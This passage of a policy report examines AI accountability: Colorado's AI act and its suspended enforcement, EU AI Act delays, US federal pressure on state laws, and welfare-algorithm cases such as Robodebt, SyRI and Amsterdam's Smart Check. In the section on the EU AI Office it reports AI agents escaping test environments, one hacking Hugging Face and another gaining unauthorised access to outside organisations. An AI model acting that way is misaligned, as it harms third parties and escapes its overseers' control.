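Business groups also want more time. Crenshaw asks for at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period or staged start dates. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define those words. Applicants also can't tell whether the state would act on an ordinary violation. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups have asked for stronger rules.

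Even after 1 January, the attorney general can't enforce the act straight away. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement of the 2024 act and of any replacement passed in the same legislative session (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The suspension protects every company, although only xAI sued. It bars investigations and penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block the law. xAI has 28 days to make that request once the attorney general adopts final rules, and the docket showed no request by mid-November.

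Suppose the attorney general adopts the rules on 15 December 2026 and xAI files on 12 January 2027. If the court takes three months and refuses to block the law, the suspension will cover violations up to 26 April. For a violation the next day, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it, if he thinks that is possible. The first lawsuit over an ordinary mistake could then come in late June at the earliest. The state can skip the 60 days if a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the whole 60-day procedure expires in 2030.

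The act gives people no new right to sue. If the hotel chain rejected someone in February 2027 and never sent her an explanation, the order would bar the only official who can enforce that duty from ever acting on the violation, unless the court changed the order. She could still sue under existing discrimination law if she had evidence.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of an extra full-time employee, which is about two days a week, or perhaps 800 hours a year. If one investigation took 200 hours, the new staff time would cover four a year, leaving no time to answer complaints. The department can move people from other consumer protection work, and it will have less to enforce than under the 2024 act. Still, New York City's consumer agency got no new resources for its hiring law and barely enforced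 it.

### The EU moves its dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the EU AI Act. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

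The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that companies' duties were postponed to give EU policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. The European Commission had also blamed member states for appointing their national authorities late. Both problems were real, but public bodies had caused much of the delay they used to justify the postponement.

Defenders of the omnibus reply that it keeps most of the duties and changes only their dates. That is largely right for a hiring tool first sold in 2028. But a provider that puts its tool on the market before December 2027 can avoid the new duties until it significantly changes the tool's design. The omnibus gives providers 16 more months to qualify for this exemption, which could be permanent.

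The duties for AI in regulated products could also shrink. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission must now specify which of these systems may follow limited versions of the Act's requirements, and under what conditions. Until it does, defenders of these duties can't promise that they will survive unchanged.

Repeated delays also give companies a reason to put off preparing. Suppose a company can prepare now for €200,000, or wait until the last few months and pay €250,000 because experts will be scarce. If it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the EU will drop the duty altogether, waiting is cheaper on average. If enough companies wait, few will be ready when the duty takes effect, and lawmakers will have another reason to postpone it.

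The final law makes a second delay somewhat harder because it sets fixed dates, which the EU could move only by passing another law. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Most of the standards are still missing, though.

### The AI Office's first cases

The EU didn't postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office. The Commission counted more than 125 staff at the office in 2025, but that included people who promote AI research and investment, not just those who supervise companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the omnibus then expanded the office's enforcement role. Each investigator may therefore have more work unless the Commission hires more staff.

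The office has nevertheless started work. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily provided some documents, but the office judged them insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

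*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's planned investigations could open as early as December. If they do, the office will have opened a case about four months after getting its powers.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments, so the exemption could cover those incidents if the models weren't yet on sale.

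The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that this limit applies because OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face's real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to hack another company. The Commission has a better argument in the duties for the most capable models, which require developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would be hard to explain if everything before sale were exempt, though the companies could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market.

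The answer affects more than these two cases, because developers also use their newest models internally before selling them. If the companies' interpretation holds, the Commission could lack power over some of the most serious incidents even if it has enough staff and political support.

### Washington and the states

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's was the only state law the order mentioned by name. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against that law in 2026. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this appeared to be the administration's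 first attempt since the order to have a court strike down a state AI law.

The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so he needs a court or Congress to override it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The administration published a legislative framework in March 2026. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding certain duties for frontier developers, but Congress hasn't passed it.

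The pressure hasn't stopped states from legislating. Illinois adopted its audit requirement for frontier developers seven months after the executive order. Colorado's legislature passed a chatbot safety law in the same month that it replaced the 2024 act. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, chatbot operators will have to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, have procedures for conversations about suicide, and report to the attorney general every year. Because the legislature added these duties, it probably had not simply given in to the industry.

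Anyone can compare Colorado's two acts, read the court's order and see how little money the state set aside. The federal government's system for testing frontier models is harder to check. The administration finished its testing framework in August, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Officials may have strengthened the tests since then, or weakened them for a favoured company, but outsiders can't find out, so they can't tell whether the regulator has kept its powers.

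### Correction or retreat?

The changes in Colorado and the EU could be sensible corrections to rules that nobody was ready to apply. They could also show that companies and their political allies can get rid of a duty by resisting it until just before it takes effect.

In Colorado, the order of events partly supports the first reading. Lawmakers had twice tried to rewrite the act before they began the successful attempt, and critics on both sides wanted changes. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new act as the result of several years of negotiation. So the lawsuit didn't start the rewrite, though it may have affected what legislators were willing to keep. The new act omits the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, the Justice Department's main targets.

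It is harder to show that the dropped duties were unworkable. No company ever had to comply with them, so the legislature relied on forecasts of the burden. Canadian federal departments have had to write impact assessments since 2020. A private employer has more to fear from lawsuits, but the legislature could have addressed that with a shorter form, a later start or some protection for companies that reported and fixed problems. Removing the assessment entirely looks more like a retreat, even though the legislature acted lawfully and kept some useful rights.

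The EU's delay is easier to defend as a correction, because the main duties for hiring and credit are still in the Act with a date attached. That judgement depends on the date holding. Several decisions over the next two years should make the two readings easier to tell apart:

| When | Decision | More like correction | More like retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Colorado's response to xAI's request to block the new act | The attorney general defends the act and opens investigations when the freeze ends | The state agrees to a longer freeze or another rewrite |
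| December 2027 | Start of the EU's duties for listed high-risk uses | National authorities ask providers for their technical files | A second postponement, or authorities with nobody to read the files |
| January 2028 | Colorado's first annual enforcement report | Warnings to companies, and lawsuits against those that ignored them | No warnings and no sign that anyone looked for violations |
| By the end of 2028 | The Commission's planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic | A reasoned decision, including one that clears the companies | Cases that stay open for years, or never begin |

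Colorado's report must list how many companies got a chance to correct a violation, how many failed to do so, and how many lawsuits the attorney general filed. If all three numbers are zero, that could mean companies complied or that the department didn't check. The department could find out by asking 50 randomly chosen employers how they use hiring software. At ten hours per employer, that would take 500 of the 800 hours that the legislature paid for.

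The Commission could also lose in court without retreating. If a judge decides that the EU's research exemption covers the Hugging Face incident, the Commission will have tried to use its powers and learned their limits. The EU's response would then be better evidence of whether it is retreating, because it could amend the Act to cover unreleased models as quickly as it did to give companies more time.

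## Does any of this change conduct or help the people harmed?

A regulator can keep its powers and staff for years without making much difference to the people it should protect. To find out whether it helps them, someone has to check whether the organisation changed what it was doing after a fault was discovered, and whether the people harmed got anything back. Researchers rarely do this. The evidence is mainly a follow-up study of face analysis software, a review of published audits, and a few welfare cases documented by courts, inquiries and journalists.

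### Five face analysis companies

The audit *Gender Shades* tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies people in photographs as men or women. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies an anonymised version of the paper in December 2017 and published it with the companies' names in February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August with the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the group it did worst on and the group it did best on.

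| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their products became more accurate overall. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

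The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested them in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 55 points then, Amazon would have improved by more than Microsoft. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name. The companies' responses are better evidence that the audit had an effect. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates.

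The improvement was also narrow, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from face matching, in which NIST later found large racial differences. Results also depended on how the tester counted. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

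IBM tried to fix the problem by building a more diverse collection of faces, but it took the photographs from Flickr, whose users couldn't have agreed to this use when they uploaded them.

Campaigners and legislators used the audit to argue about whether police should have facial recognition at all. In June 2020, after mass protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the market, Amazon paused sales to police for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to them until there was a federal law. The protests probably influenced the companies more than the two-year-old audit did, but the audit had given critics numbers to cite. It did not help people whom an earlier version of the software had already misidentified.

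### Which audits had consequences

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues looked for effects like these across the field. They counted any independent assessment meant to hold someone accountable as an audit, so their review included investigative journalism. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined prominent examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms, consultancies and companies' own published reports.

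Journalists' audits had the most impact. After reporting by ProPublica and The Markup, for example, a settlement with the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaigners and lawyers also got results by going to court or threatening to. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal organisation Foxglove helped end the Home Office's use of a visa-sorting algorithm.

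The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and only 14% of the abstracts of studies testing a product, model or algorithm used the word "accountability". The effects of consultancies' audits were even harder to find. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in its hiring tools after ORCAA's audit, but it announced changes only after a campaign group complained to the FTC.

This ranking doesn't measure how likely an investigation is to succeed. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news organisations, and an investigation that changes nothing is less likely to become prominent. A consultancy may also have persuaded a client to withdraw a harmful tool but be required by contract to keep this secret.

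Their more practical conclusion is that the type of auditor and the timing matter less than the audit's aims and what the auditor does with the results. Audits had more effect when they named a target and made specific demands. *Gender Shades* fits that pattern, which is also a reason to doubt the effect of New York's hiring audits, since they make no demands.

### SyRI

Welfare systems are a harder test because the organisation at fault is often the government itself. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine data about citizens and detect possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Civil society groups and two individuals asked a court to stop it. The State replied that the legislation had enough safeguards to protect everyone's privacy (The Hague District Court, 2020).

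The court disagreed, ruling on 5 February 2020 that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). It found that the benefits to the government didn't justify the intrusion. A Dutch case note, *AB 2020/236* (2020), describes the system's main fault as a lack of transparency and verifiability. The judges therefore didn't need to establish how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been very difficult with such an opaque system.

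According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, several cities including Rotterdam had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government didn't appeal the ruling. So the case changed official conduct, partly before the ruling, but its aim was to stop the system rather than to compensate people.

The ruling didn't end risk scoring in Dutch welfare. Rotterdam had another algorithm for detecting welfare fraud and suspended it only after journalists investigated it for bias.

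### The childcare benefits scandal

A much larger scandal was emerging at the same time. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

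The algorithm helped decide whom to check, but a harsh reading of the law caused much of the financial damage. A parent who had received €10,000 could have to repay all of it if she couldn't prove she had paid her own €200 contribution. A less biased algorithm would have spread these demands more evenly among parents, but the demands would have been just as unfair.

Two of the usual checks failed. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how the tax authority had treated more than 200 families and recommended compensation, which the authority didn't pay at the time. Parents could also go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A lawyer for some of the families, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament kept pursuing the matter until parliament held an inquiry. The inquiry's report of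 December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the next month.

The prime minister's party again won the most seats in the election two months later, and he stayed in office. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine came to about €79 for each of the 35,000 parents, and the tax authority paid it with public money. Compensation cost the state far more, because the government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, which would come to just over €1 billion for 35,000 people. Parliament and the press secured this compensation after the courts had helped the tax authority for years.

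### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which needed no machine learning, relied heavily on income averaging. This method spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then has no income for six months and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If people with that income can't get the benefit, the system will calculate that she owes 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, when she actually owes nothing.

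In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services received advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone had passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted with it until November 2019. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but left the question of whether the scheme was lawful out of the published report. The royal commission believed this gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. A weak outside review therefore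 helped an unlawful system survive, much as critics of audit-washing would expect.

Some recipients won at a tribunal, but each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and didn't change the system. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made these cases public, but the government didn't appeal, so other recipients couldn't learn how many people had won.

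A welfare recipient brought a test case in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government conceded the case and, in the same month, stopped raising debts by averaging alone. By then it had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the 2021 judgment quoted in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*.

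The government withdrew the Robodebt debts and promised to refund the money. A class action then produced a A$112 million settlement, but almost a third of the 648,000 class members got no payment (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*). The others got about A$260 each on average.

The royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022, uncovered evidence that the claimants hadn't had when they settled. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach set aside the first settlement and approved a new one in June. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that the new settlement adds A$475 million and that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. That is an average of about A$3,800 each.

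The inquiry therefore made the lawsuit worth far more, but the money is arriving very late. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment of their losses must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Those who missed the registration deadline will get nothing from the new settlement.

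Few officials faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate, partly because it couldn't impose sanctions, as Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It later reversed that decision and found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. One had misled another department while the cabinet submission was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman.

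The commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation aren't admissible in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions may discover more than the police would, but that evidence may be useless for punishing anyone.

In 2017, the government took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes her calling the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

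The Robodebt scandal changed how the Australian government prepares policy. The royal commission recommended that proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on budgets and on dealing with the Ombudsman. But when the anti-corruption commission published its findings in March 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

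### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from the Dutch scandals. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its design let staff see how each piece affected an application's score.

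The entry for *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register lists assessments of privacy, human rights and ethics. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, advised the city to stop, arguing that the model intruded on everyone's privacy to catch a small number of irregularities. The city removed some variables that the council had criticised but went ahead.

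Amsterdam tested the first model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the results using several definitions of fairness. In the table, "wrongly flagged" means that the model picked out an application that didn't warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
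|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should have been left alone | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The same disagreement followed ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, but here a public body had to choose a definition of fairness before using the system. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

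The city then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from different groups, and the gap between nationalities nearly disappeared. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened, which the city hadn't checked for.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants doing worse than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. In its own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city reports fewer false positives and better performance than the old method, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

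Ruling out discrimination had been a condition for continuing the pilot, and under either account the city couldn't do it. The alderman in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

This is the best example here of internal assessment changing a decision, but the paperwork alone wasn't enough, since three approved reviews hadn't predicted the pilot's results. The decision changed because there was a live test with a condition for stopping, and a politician who expected to answer for the outcome. He told the council he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm, and that critics would have been right to attack him.

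When Amsterdam tested its old process, it found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has returned to that process and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, objected to using people's past data to judge them at all. His objection is closer to the case for prohibition than to a request for better tests.

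The public record wasn't fully updated either. The register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff and doesn't explain why the city dropped it.

### Who did the work

| | SyRI | Childcare benefits | Robodebt | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in place | Safeguards in the legislation | Ombudsman and administrative courts | Legal advice, tribunal and Ombudsman | Impact assessments, bias tests, outside advice |
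| Who brought the fault to light | Campaign groups in court | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | Recipients and their lawyers, then a royal commission | City staff, the Participation Council and an adviser |
| Sanction | Order to stop | Cabinet resigned, small fine | Corruption findings, no prosecutions | Pilot cancelled |
| Repair | Not part of the case | At least €30,000 offered per parent | Refunds and two settlements | No compensation scheme |

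A court, an ombudsman or an assessment wasn't enough in these cases. Dutch judges stopped SyRI but backed the tax authority over childcare benefits. Australian tribunal members understood what was wrong with Robodebt years before it ended, but they could rule only on the debt in the case before them. The SyRI claimants challenged the legislation itself, so one judgment applied to everyone.

Amsterdam also had much less to lose by stopping. It hadn't yet built Smart Check into its budget or routine work, whereas Robodebt began as a measure to save the Australian government money. An official who found a similar fault after three years of use would have had to admit to thousands of wrong decisions and perhaps pay compensation. That supports testing before full deployment, when faults are easier to admit.

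Liability did get money to Australians, but mostly after the government had conceded that the scheme was unlawful and a taxpayer-funded public inquiry had collected evidence. A private claimant suing a software company can't count on a similar concession or inquiry.

These cases are famous, whereas a department that drops a bad system at the design stage rarely gets publicity. They therefore show ways accountability can work or fail, but not how often each happens.

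### How to measure the effect of a law

Few studies measure harm before and after an accountability law takes effect. Researchers more often count audits, register entries or fines, which are easier to find. The Gujarat trial is a better model because it measured pollution as well as the auditors' honesty.

A government could run a similar study when it introduces new rules for welfare algorithms. Suppose 200 local offices use software to decide whom to investigate or ask for repayment. The government can't inspect them all at once, so it phases in the rules over four years, with 50 randomly chosen offices starting each year. Once the rules apply to an office, it has to test its system on live cases, tell people when software has affected a decision, and correct similar cases when it finds an error. Inspectors visit a random selection of the offices already covered.

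Before the first group of offices adopts the new rules, and every year afterwards, independent caseworkers recheck a random sample of decisions from all the offices without knowing which were made under the new rules. If wrong repayment demands fall from 8% to 5% in the first group, and from 8% to 7% in the offices still waiting, the best estimate is that the rules cut them by two percentage points. The remaining one-point fall probably came from something that affected every office, such as simpler benefit forms.

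Counting complaints instead could give the wrong answer. Suppose an office makes 800 wrong demands a year and 5% of the people affected complain, producing 40 complaints. If the new rules cut the errors to 500, but clearer notices lead 20% of the people affected to complain, complaints will rise to 100 even though harm has fallen by more than a third.

The reviewers would need about 2,200 independent decisions in each group to detect a difference between 7% and 5%. Decisions from the same office tend to be similar, so it would be safer to sample 100 from each of 50 offices per group. To compare the first group with 50 of the waiting offices, the reviewers would then have to re-examine 10,000 decisions a year. That is a lot of work, but Australia's new settlement alone allows up to A$60 million for administration.

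The study should also record how long it takes people to get their money back, and how many get it without complaining. A rule that prevents new errors may do nothing for people who have already paid. If an office drops its software, the reviewers should keep checking its decisions, since caseworkers may make as many mistakes as the model did.

The EU's high-risk rules will start across the whole Union in December 2027, so no group will start later and serve as a comparison. But national authorities still have a year to collect baseline data, and they could choose at random which providers and public bodies to inspect first. If they begin collecting data only after the rules apply, they will have no earlier results to measure change against, which was the problem Raji and Buolamwini had with Amazon.
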